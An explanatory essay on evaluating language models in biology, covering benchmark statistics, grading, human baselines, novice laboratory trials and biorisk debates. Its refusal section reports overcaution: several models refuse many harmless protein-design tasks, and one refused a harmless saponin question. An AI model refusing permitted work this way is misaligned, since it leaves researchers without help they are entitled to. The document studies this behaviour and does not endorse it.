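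Rubrics can also award points for content that the question didn't ask for. One published LifeSciBench task supplies data from a cervical tumour and asks for the one or two most promising targets for certain kinds of therapy. The criteria shown are worth 76 points, including credit for naming five targets and three points for a comment on a different type of drug that the question never mentions. An answer that discusses only the two targets the rubric favours, and is otherwise perfect, would lose 18 points. It would still pass with 76%, but one more five-point mistake would take it just below 70%. The paper leaves out some of the criteria, so the real margin will differ. All the criteria shown add points, so a model loses no points by listing as many targets as it can.

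Errors by the automated grader affect the pass rate more than the average. Suppose a rubric has 25 equal criteria and an answer meets 17 of them, or 68%. If the grader wrongly marks one more as met, the score rises to 72% and the answer passes. If the grader is wrong on 4% of criteria, in either direction, about 15% of such answers will pass when they should fail. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but they make the result on any one task near the pass mark unreliable.

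OpenAI had independent experts mark a sample of the answers with the same rubrics and compared their scores and pass decisions with the automated grader's. Agreement on pass decisions is the stricter check, because two markers can give very similar scores and still disagree about which answers reach 70%. A tester with limited time for hand marking would do best to start with the answers that scored between about 60% and 80%.

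## Running the test and putting error bars on the result

Once the questions, answer key and grader are ready, a tester has to choose how to run the model and estimate how much chance could have affected the score. Published results often omit this estimate, but readers can usually work it out themselves with a calculator. One early study of biology questions is small enough to work through in full.

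### A 108-question exam from 2023

*Evaluating the Potential of Leading Large Language Models in Reasoning Biology Questions* (Gong, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude 2 and SenseNova on 108 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 59 covered basic molecular biology, 17 laboratory techniques, 15 metabolic engineering (changing a microbe's chemistry so that it makes a useful product) and 17 synthetic biology. Two biology professors reviewed the questions. Each model answered the questions five times, with a differently worded prompt each time. GPT-4 averaged 90% and the others between 70% and 80%.

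Gong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was proficient in logical reasoning. But all five prompts asked for a single letter and no explanation, and these models wrote no hidden reasoning before they replied. GPT-4 may still have combined facts internally to reach some answers. We can't distinguish that from recall, because the study had no altered questions and no written working to examine. Rerunning the exam with written working allowed would have been an easy extra check, since a higher score would suggest that some questions needed several steps.

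### How far chance can move a score

If Gong and colleagues had written a different 108 questions of the same kind, GPT-4 would probably have scored a little more or less than 90%. The usual 95% margin for this sampling error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*),

where *s* is the score and *N* the number of questions. For GPT-4 it is 5.7 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. The margin covers only the luck of which questions were in the exam. Wrong official answers and leaked questions can add errors of their own.

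The margins in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* match this formula. GPT-5 scored 25.3 ± 1.7% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. A similar score on only the 275 or so biology and medicine questions would have a margin of about 5 points.

The formula is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, however few questions there are.

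GPT-4 answered all 15 metabolic engineering questions correctly. Gong and colleagues described it as especially good at them, but the perfect score is weak evidence that it was any better at metabolic engineering than at the rest of the exam. A model with a true accuracy of 82% would get all 15 right about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

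(*s* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*), with *z* = 1.96.

The table compares it with the usual formula. The cloning result comes from the June rerun of LABBench2, in which GPT-5.2 completed 4 of 14 tasks.

| Result | Questions | Score | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole 2023 exam | 108 | 90% | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| GPT-4, metabolic engineering | 15 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
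| GPT-5.2, LABBench2 cloning | 14 | 29% | 5% to 52% | 12% to 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96% | 93% to 99% | 92% to 98% |

### Five prompts do not make 540 questions

Each model gave 540 answers in the 2023 exam, and putting 540 into the formula would shrink GPT-4's margin to 2.5 points. That would be a mistake, because asking the same question five times mostly produces the same mark five times. If *R* is the number of runs and *ρ* the correlation between the marks on different runs, the answers are worth about

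*RN* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*)

separate questions. Gong and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.87 for GPT-4, so its 540 answers are worth about 121 questions. The margin falls only from 5.7 points to 5.4.

The correlations are also the study's best evidence of consistency. GPT-4's was 0.87, while the other four models' ranged from 0.57 to 0.67. At GPT-4's accuracy, a correlation of 0.87 means that two prompts lead to different marks on only two or three of the 108 questions. For a model with 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.62, the marks differ on about 15 questions.

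Gong and colleagues also cite standard deviations of 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.40 to 0.45 for the other models as evidence of GPT-4's consistency. But for marks of 0 or 1, a score of *s* has a standard deviation of √(*s*(1 − *s*)), which is 0.30 for a score of 90%, 0.40 for 80% and 0.45 for 72%. The reported figures therefore appear to restate the scores. A model that scored 90% and gave the same answers every time would also have a standard deviation of 0.30.

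The same exam score can have two valid margins of error, depending on which kind of accuracy it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As ExecutiveGov summarises them, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions, and the second is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. GPT-4's margin is 5.4 points for generalized accuracy but only about 0.9 for benchmark accuracy, because there only the model's answers vary. The pooled margin of 2.5 points is wrong for both kinds of accuracy.

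Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same issue in a larger experiment. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Pooling the runs made the margins of error about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide for the same 99. With correct margins for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

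### How many runs are worth paying for

The variance of an average score has one part from the questions and another from the model's varying answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. If *D* and *P* are their sizes for a single question, the variance of the score is

(*D* + *P*/*R*) / *N*.

Running each question more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding questions also reduces the error from the choice of questions. For the typical model in the programming study, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the margin of error by at most 14%. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed every time or failed every time, so repeating them added little. Repeated runs would help more on a biology test with more questions of medium difficulty.

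On a fixed budget, the best number of runs per question is √(*P*/*D*) × √(cost of a new question / cost of a run). The first factor was about 0.53 in the programming study. If it were the same for a biology test, with expert questions at $100 each and runs at $1, the best number would be about five. If a run cost $25, as it easily can with an agent, it would be one.

It's still worth running at least part of the test two or three times, because a single run can't show how much the answers vary. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each setup 30 times on six benchmarks and found that results varied even at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling so that the model should always choose the most probable next token.

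To calculate a margin from several runs, the tester can average the marks for each question, take the standard deviation of those averages, divide it by √*N* and multiply by 1.96.

### Fourteen cloning tasks

Each of the 14 cloning tasks in LABBench2 is worth 7 percentage points. If a model completes half of them, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 27% to 73%, so the result shows little more than that the model can do some cloning tasks and not others. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

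Comparing two models is no easier. If they differ on five tasks and the same model wins all five, a result this lopsided would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. To get below the usual 5% threshold, the better model would need to succeed on at least six tasks that the other failed and fail none that the other passed, a gap of at least 43 points. With so few tasks, the gains that Laurent and colleagues saw when some models received the DNA sequences as files may well be due to chance.

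Large sets can have the same problem if their questions are similar. The 400 sequence questions in LABBench2 come from 20 templates, each with 20 versions, and success varied a lot between templates. If the marks within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the 400 questions would give about as much information as 38 independent ones. A score of 60%, used to estimate how the model handles sequence tasks in general, would then have a margin of error of about 16 points instead of 5. The smaller margin is fine for someone who only needs the model to have those 20 skills.

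When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is better than checking whether their margins of error overlap. Suppose model A gets 170 of 200 questions right and model B gets 160. If A alone is right on 20 questions and B alone on 10, the difference is 5 ± 5.3 points, so it could be chance. If A alone is right on 14 and B alone on 4, the difference is 5 ± 4.1 points, and A is probably better. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would give a margin of 7.4 points in both cases.

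### The prompt

A tester who tries several prompts and reports the best score will overstate the model's accuracy even if all the prompts are equally good. On an exam like the 2023 one, picking the best of five prompts would add about 1 point for a model as consistent as GPT-4 and about 3 points for one like the other models. To avoid this, the tester can choose the prompt with a few spare questions, then use it unchanged on the real test.

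Gong and colleagues did better by averaging over all five prompts. But they used each prompt only once, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from the wording and how much from the model's randomness. Small tests can also miss the effect of wording. With 99 problems, Zhou and colleagues could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 5 points between their two prompts.

Wording can have a much larger effect on whether a model answers at all. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how often models refuse questions about protein design. In a side experiment, they put four alternative versions of a general instruction before 36 questions, some harmless and some sensitive. The refusal rates of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro changed by 27 to 87 percentage points between versions, while those of two Claude models changed by less than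 7.

### Reasoning length

On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rises and then falls as answers get longer, but this doesn't show how long a model should reason. The researchers grouped answers by the length the models happened to produce rather than assigning lengths, and models tend to write more on questions they find hard. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and 30,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 30% right. Accuracy falls with length, but cutting the hard answers to 2,000 tokens might lower accuracy on those questions from 30% to 10%.

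A better test runs the same questions at different reasoning settings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this in November with 544 short questions about everyday logic, counting, text and pictures, none of which needs specialist knowledge of biology. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 79.3% correctly at its low reasoning setting and 91.7% at its highest. GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 94.9% to 97.8%. Gemini 4 Neon scored about 97% at both settings, although it used about twelve times as many reasoning tokens at the higher one.

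The only biology comparison of this kind from recent months, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), used a question about saponin, a soap-like plant compound that laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient sample before they look for microbes. A molecular biologist graded several models' reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 60% at its high setting and 85% at its maximum. At the high setting, it missed an important effect of the high salt concentration. Kimi K3 rose from 75% to 85% and GLM 5.3 from 70% to 75%. With one question, one grader and one answer per setting, the gains could easily be luck.

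A limit on output length can also lower a score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the limit before answering in 2% of its attempts, and these counted as failures. A tester should count such cases separately, since raising the limit might fix them.

### Tools

Giving a model tools changes what a question tests. One kind of sequence task in LABBench2 asks for the GC content of a stretch of DNA (the share of its letters that are G or C). A model without tools has to count accurately over hundreds of letters, while one that can run code only has to write a one-line program. Both skills are reasonable to test, but neither is much evidence of how well the model understands genes.

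Laurent and colleagues found that on the sequence and cloning tasks, models that differed without tools scored much more alike with them. A ranking based on runs without tools may therefore be irrelevant to a laboratory that always uses them. Tools helped much less when the answer was in a database or a paper's supplementary files. The models could often find the right source but not the information inside it.

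Two agents with "web search and code" may still have different search engines, software and step limits. The fairest comparison gives every model the same tools through the same program. A company may reply that its model works best with its own software, and that customers will use it that way. The tester can then report both scores, using the shared setup to compare models and the companies' own setups to compare products.

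### One success and repeated success

A model that gets five out of six tries right could be described as 83%, 100% or 33% accurate. The first figure is its chance of success on one try. The second is the chance of at least one success if a tester draws four of the six tries at random, and the third is the chance that all four are successes. Researchers write the last two as pass@4 and pass^4. With *n* tries, *c* of them correct, and C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the formulas are

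pass@4 = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4)/C(*n*, 4).

Kelly and colleagues used a stricter version of the second measure. They grouped their questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and ran every question six times. A model's main score is the chance that it gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

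| Model, highest reasoning setting | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart when scored on one try, but 29 points apart when all 16 tries must be right. Some widening is inevitable because one error fails a whole family. If its errors were spread randomly across questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does so 92.4% of the time, which means its errors cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

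More reasoning improved models' consistency more on text than on pictures. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from its high reasoning setting to its low one, its 16-out-of-16 score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, and miscounting was one of the main kinds. GPT-6 Astra's trouble counting bacterial colonies looks similar, so a biology test that uses photographs should probably repeat the photograph questions more times than the written ones.

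Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the numbers would be different on an ordinary set of questions. They also have no comparable figure for people. Volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each volunteer tried a question only once and none saw the variants.

The right measure for a biology test depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. If a laboratory uses a model to design PCR primers and can reject bad ones by simulation, at least one good design in four attempts may be enough. A clinic that asks a model to interpret each patient's genetic variant once, with no such check, needs it to be right every time. A best-of-eight score like the one reported for BABE would be the wrong figure for that clinic, and even an average wouldn't show which answers it could trust.

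### Refusals of harmless questions

Weidener and colleagues measured refusals on 47 harmless protein-design tasks, such as designing a protein that binds to EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. All the targets were ordinary human proteins. They ran each task five times on each of 19 models in May 2026.

| Model | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% |
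| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% |

These models are no longer the newest, and refusal rates can change abruptly between versions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as often as its predecessor. Rates also depend on the task. The four Claude models together refused 10% of the harmless questions about predicting protein structure and 84% of those about designing enzymes. Refusals would therefore lower their scores much more on a benchmark with many enzyme-design questions than on one about structures.

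The published interval for Claude Opus 4.7, 70.8% to 81.6%, seems to have been calculated as if the five tries at each task were independent. If the model nearly always made the same decision about a task, there were effectively only 47 observations, and the margin would be about 12 points on either side. The big differences in the table would remain after that correction.

Refusals still affect the scores of newer models. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 refused the saponin question on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four open-weight models answered it. It also refused 1.6% of its attempts at the everyday questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Those refusals lowered its 16-out-of-16 score from 67.4% to 63.0%, because a single refusal fails the whole family.

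A refusal may come from a filter that the company runs alongside the model, so the same model can refuse more or less often depending on how the tester accesses it. The tester should access the model the same way the intended users do and publish the number of refusals, so that readers can calculate the score with or without them.

### How companies report their runs

Companies have run the same biology test in different ways and left different details out of their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three safety reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test.

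An easier question format probably hid the improvement in practical virology between OpenAI's o1 and its newer model, o3. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both in the format it recommends, where the model has to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. However, the early version that OpenAI used also had slightly different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

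Google's report gave margins of error for its virology scores but no human scores for comparison, while the other two reports gave human scores but no margins. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results to show how much such scores help a reader. On the virology test, however, the comparison favors the model because, as they point out, the human scores came from the harder format and the model's from the easier one.

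Of the 23 items on the checklist, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and seven by none. No report showed an example question, fully described how the company had prompted and run the model, or specified what result would have changed its conclusion. Companies could easily add an example question and black out anything dangerous.

Some reporting has become more detailed since then. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton replied that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy. They based this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models.

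### Companies that lead on their own tests

OpenAI's models came first on LifeSciBench and GeneBench-Pro, both of which OpenAI wrote. The company also decided how to run its rivals' models and which of them to leave out of later comparisons.

A company's staff choose the tasks and also know which prompts and settings suit their own models, so they can favour those models without meaning to. The lead may also be real, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on the Vals Science Index, which an outside company runs, and on Google's own *Humanity's First Exam*.

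Google's test is a counterexample. Google staff wrote the questions, generated most of the pictures with Gemini and used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, yet OpenAI's models took the top two places. The design may still have affected the ranking. To select the original questions, Kelly and colleagues used five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) and kept the questions that at least one model failed. The set may therefore contain more questions that expose weaknesses in Gemini and Claude than in GPT, and newer models may have inherited some of those weaknesses.

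A model's lead on its own company's benchmark is better evidence if it also appears when an outsider runs all the models with the same tools and settings. The evidence is stronger still if the outsider tests them on questions that the company has never used to develop its models. Without such outside tests, differences between versions of one company's model are probably more reliable than differences between companies, since the same staff tested those versions in the same way.

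### What a report must state

The examples in this list describe an invented test of 200 questions.

- **Questions:** the number, format, source and any removals, with one example. "200 short-answer genetics questions, none removed."
- **Model:** the exact version, the date, the access route and any active filters or fallback model.
- **Prompt:** the full text and how the tester chose it. "Chosen on 20 spare questions."
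- **Reasoning and tools:** the reasoning setting, the output limit, and the tools with their restrictions.
- **Runs:** the number per question and how the tester combined them. "Three runs, averaged. At least one correct answer on 165 questions and three on 146."
- **Failures without an answer:** refusals, cut-off replies and technical errors. "The model refused 20 questions on every run."
- **Score and margin:** the result, the treatment of refusals and the method for the margin. "78.0 ± 5.4% with refusals counted as wrong, from the spread of the question averages. 86.7% on the 180 questions it answered."
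- **Marking:** the grader and how often it agreed with a person.
- **Interests:** who wrote the questions, who ran the test, and whether either sells one of the models.

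## What a score says about experts and laboratory work

Even when a report gives all these details, the score alone doesn't show that the model is better than biologists or that it would be useful in a laboratory, though readers may draw either conclusion.

### What a human baseline depends on

A human baseline is the score people get on the same questions under stated conditions. It can vary with those conditions as much as a model's score varies with its prompt and tools.

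| Condition | How it can change the comparison |
|---|---|
| Number of people | If a model beats 19 of 20 experts, the share it would beat across the whole profession could be anywhere from 76% to 99% |
| Speciality | On the full GPQA question set, specialists scored about 65% and experts from other fields 34% |
| Time | A short limit hurts people on questions that need a lot of reading, but rarely affects a model |
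| Pay | Hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers gives people little reason to persist with a hard question |
| Web access and colleagues | Biologists normally look things up and ask each other |
| Choice of questions | The people and the model may have answered different ones |

Comparing a model with experts on different sets of questions can reverse the result. Suppose experts answer 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions and score 40%. A model answers all 200 and scores 50%, with 35% on the experts' 100 questions and 65% on the rest. The model is 5 points behind the experts on the questions they both answered, but their overall scores put it 10 points ahead.

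In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had people answer biology questions with and without language models. Most of those who did the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. The researchers point out that these people had little reason to cheat but also little reason to try hard.

### Virologists and the Virology Capabilities Test

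The best-known claim that models beat biologists comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions often include an image, and a solver gets credit only for identifying every correct statement. Ho and Berg (2025), in their article *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. SecureBio's more recent figure is 21.6%.

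Models reached this level some time ago. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), Cai of SecureBio said that GPT-4o had matched the median virologist. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that OpenAI's o3 then outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. The tracking site TakeoverBench, in *Biological weapons development*, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached about 61%.

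This human baseline is better than most. The experts answered questions they had not seen before, all in their own fields. Zhang et al. report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The test therefore shows that leading models solve written virology problems more often than a typical specialist working alone for up to half an hour.

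The score doesn't show that models beat a laboratory, where people can ask each other. Suppose five virologists each get 22% of the questions right, independently of one another. At least one of them would be right on 71% of the questions (1 − 0.78⁵), which is more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%. The group might not recognise which answer was right, so its real score would be lower, but a ban on asking colleagues removes something that experts rely on.

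The scoring rule also makes the gap look larger, because a single mistake makes the whole question wrong. If a question has five statements and a solver judges each one independently, an expert who judges about 74% of statements correctly will get the whole question right 22% of the time. A model that judges about 91% correctly will score 61%. The model is still clearly better in this example, but the gap in accuracy on individual statements is much smaller than its nearly threefold lead in score suggests.

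Specialists average only 22%, so some of the official answers may be disputable, although other experts reviewed the questions. The question writer has also done part of the solver's work by deciding which details matter and listing the possible explanations. Cai acknowledges that the test covers only a single question and reply, while someone with a failing experiment would normally ask several questions and try things in between.

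### Novices answering questions with a model's help

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people with little biology experience could use models to get better answers on eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and political science did the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the web. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without models. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

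Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so most answers were still wrong. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, but they may have had more time than the experts. The study allowed up to 13 hours for its longest tasks, though that limit presumably didn't apply to the multiple-choice questions.

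The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a person will do with its help, even on the same questions. The results for written questions depend on only ten people. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early.

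### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of whether models help with physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well.

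The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials but no instructions.

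The models were the best available from three companies at the time. They included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Participants could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after their release in August. All the models ran without safety filters. Every participant had four hours of training in using language models before the draw.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models achieved this, as did five of the 76 without. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each one came from.

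| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
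| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The *P* values are one-sided, so each is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the models as the one observed if the models made no difference. None is below the usual 5% threshold.

The trial did not find a benefit on its main measure, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. The confidence interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate with models to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

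The best evidence that models help comes from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (*P* = 0.025). In the full sample, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. However, the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. With four independent tests and no real effects, at least one would give *P* < 0.05 about 19% of the time.

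After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit.

The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the 21 results are far from independent. Anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead.

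### From a good answer to a finished experiment

Hong and colleagues chose these models partly because they had scored well on benchmark questions about protocols, virology and cloning. But cloning was the one task in which people with models succeeded less often than people without them. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

A laboratory user has to ask a question that includes the relevant details, get a correct answer and carry it out by hand. For example, if a novice includes the right details 70% of the time, the model answers correctly 90% of the time, and the novice then does the manual work properly 50% of the time, about 32% of attempts succeed. Perfect answers from the model would raise that only to 35%, but enough practice to do the manual work properly 75% of the time would raise it to 47%.

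Manual skill is the most familiar explanation for the gap. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can describe it. But lack of practice was evidently not an absolute barrier to growing cells, since more than half of the people with only the internet did it without a teacher.

Wrong advice explains more of the failures in cloning than the original analysis suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find where the 77 people went wrong.

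Sixty of them requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces, 29 of them also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the manual stage was 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21%, using the original count. People who chose correctly may have been more careful at the bench, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with the right materials.

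Choosing the DNA pieces is a computer task much like those in LAB-Bench, but a model could still fail at it in the trial for reasons that a benchmark doesn't test. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include everything needed to answer. A novice may leave out the sequence, describe it badly or not know that the choice matters. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

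People who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed. In cell culture, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard increase in use, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong.

Novices also have trouble noticing when an experiment has failed or the advice is wrong. An expert might spot a wrong reagent suggestion before using it, while a novice may find out days later or never. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

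### Trials with other models and with experts

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. One group had an AI reasoning model and the other had only the internet. Participants had to get bacteria to produce a small protein and then have the result confirmed. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but with so few participants it was unlikely to detect anything but a very large one.

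Skilled people may get more from a model because they can carry out its suggestions and reject bad ones. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a cloning procedure 79 times as efficient in real experiments. This is good evidence that a model can contribute a useful idea to laboratory work. But the study was not a randomised trial, so it doesn't show how much faster or better a typical scientist would work with the model.

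Anthropic has tested experts with newer models, though on written work. In a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, participants' plans contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the model's system card. The reduction of about a third is substantial, but a plan with four critical failures would presumably still not work.

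No published laboratory trial seems to have given novices the models of 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that such a trial could find a larger benefit, because the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. That is plausible for cloning, where many people failed because they used the wrong DNA, but less clear for tasks that depend more on handling. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

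### The argument over biological risk

Companies use many of the same tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the early studies gave little support for this concern. The first study, with a few groups of students, did not compare language models with ordinary web search. Two later studies, one at RAND with 45 participants and one at OpenAI with 100, made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model.

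Their broader objection is that causing harm takes more than information. A person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the studies had measured only written plans. Peppin and colleagues therefore recommend studying the whole chain of steps from intention to physical harm, rather than concentrating on the information a model can provide.

The objection about the chain of steps still holds, and the Hong trial supports it. The conclusion that models posed no immediate risk is harder to apply now because it relied on models no newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3. Small studies without a significant result also can't rule out a moderate benefit, and neither can the Hong trial.

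Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than LAB-Bench because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find online. In LAB-Bench's protocol questions, the model has to find an error planted in a procedure, but a real user could look up the correct version.

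They also found that companies disclosed too little about their other tests. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet, who scored 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, which nobody could have reached if the maximum score was 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant.

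Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that, based on its test results, it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with a basic scientific education. Its Frontier Red Team called the decision precautionary in a post. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model could provide such help.

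SecureBio defends its tests on similar grounds. Cai describes a set of tests that each measure one capability, so that testers can combine them to assess different threats. SecureBio also has tests in which agents write scripts or procedures for biological tasks, and it has checked some of the procedures in a laboratory. This partly answers the complaint that its questions are only on paper, but it doesn't show what a novice would do with the procedures.

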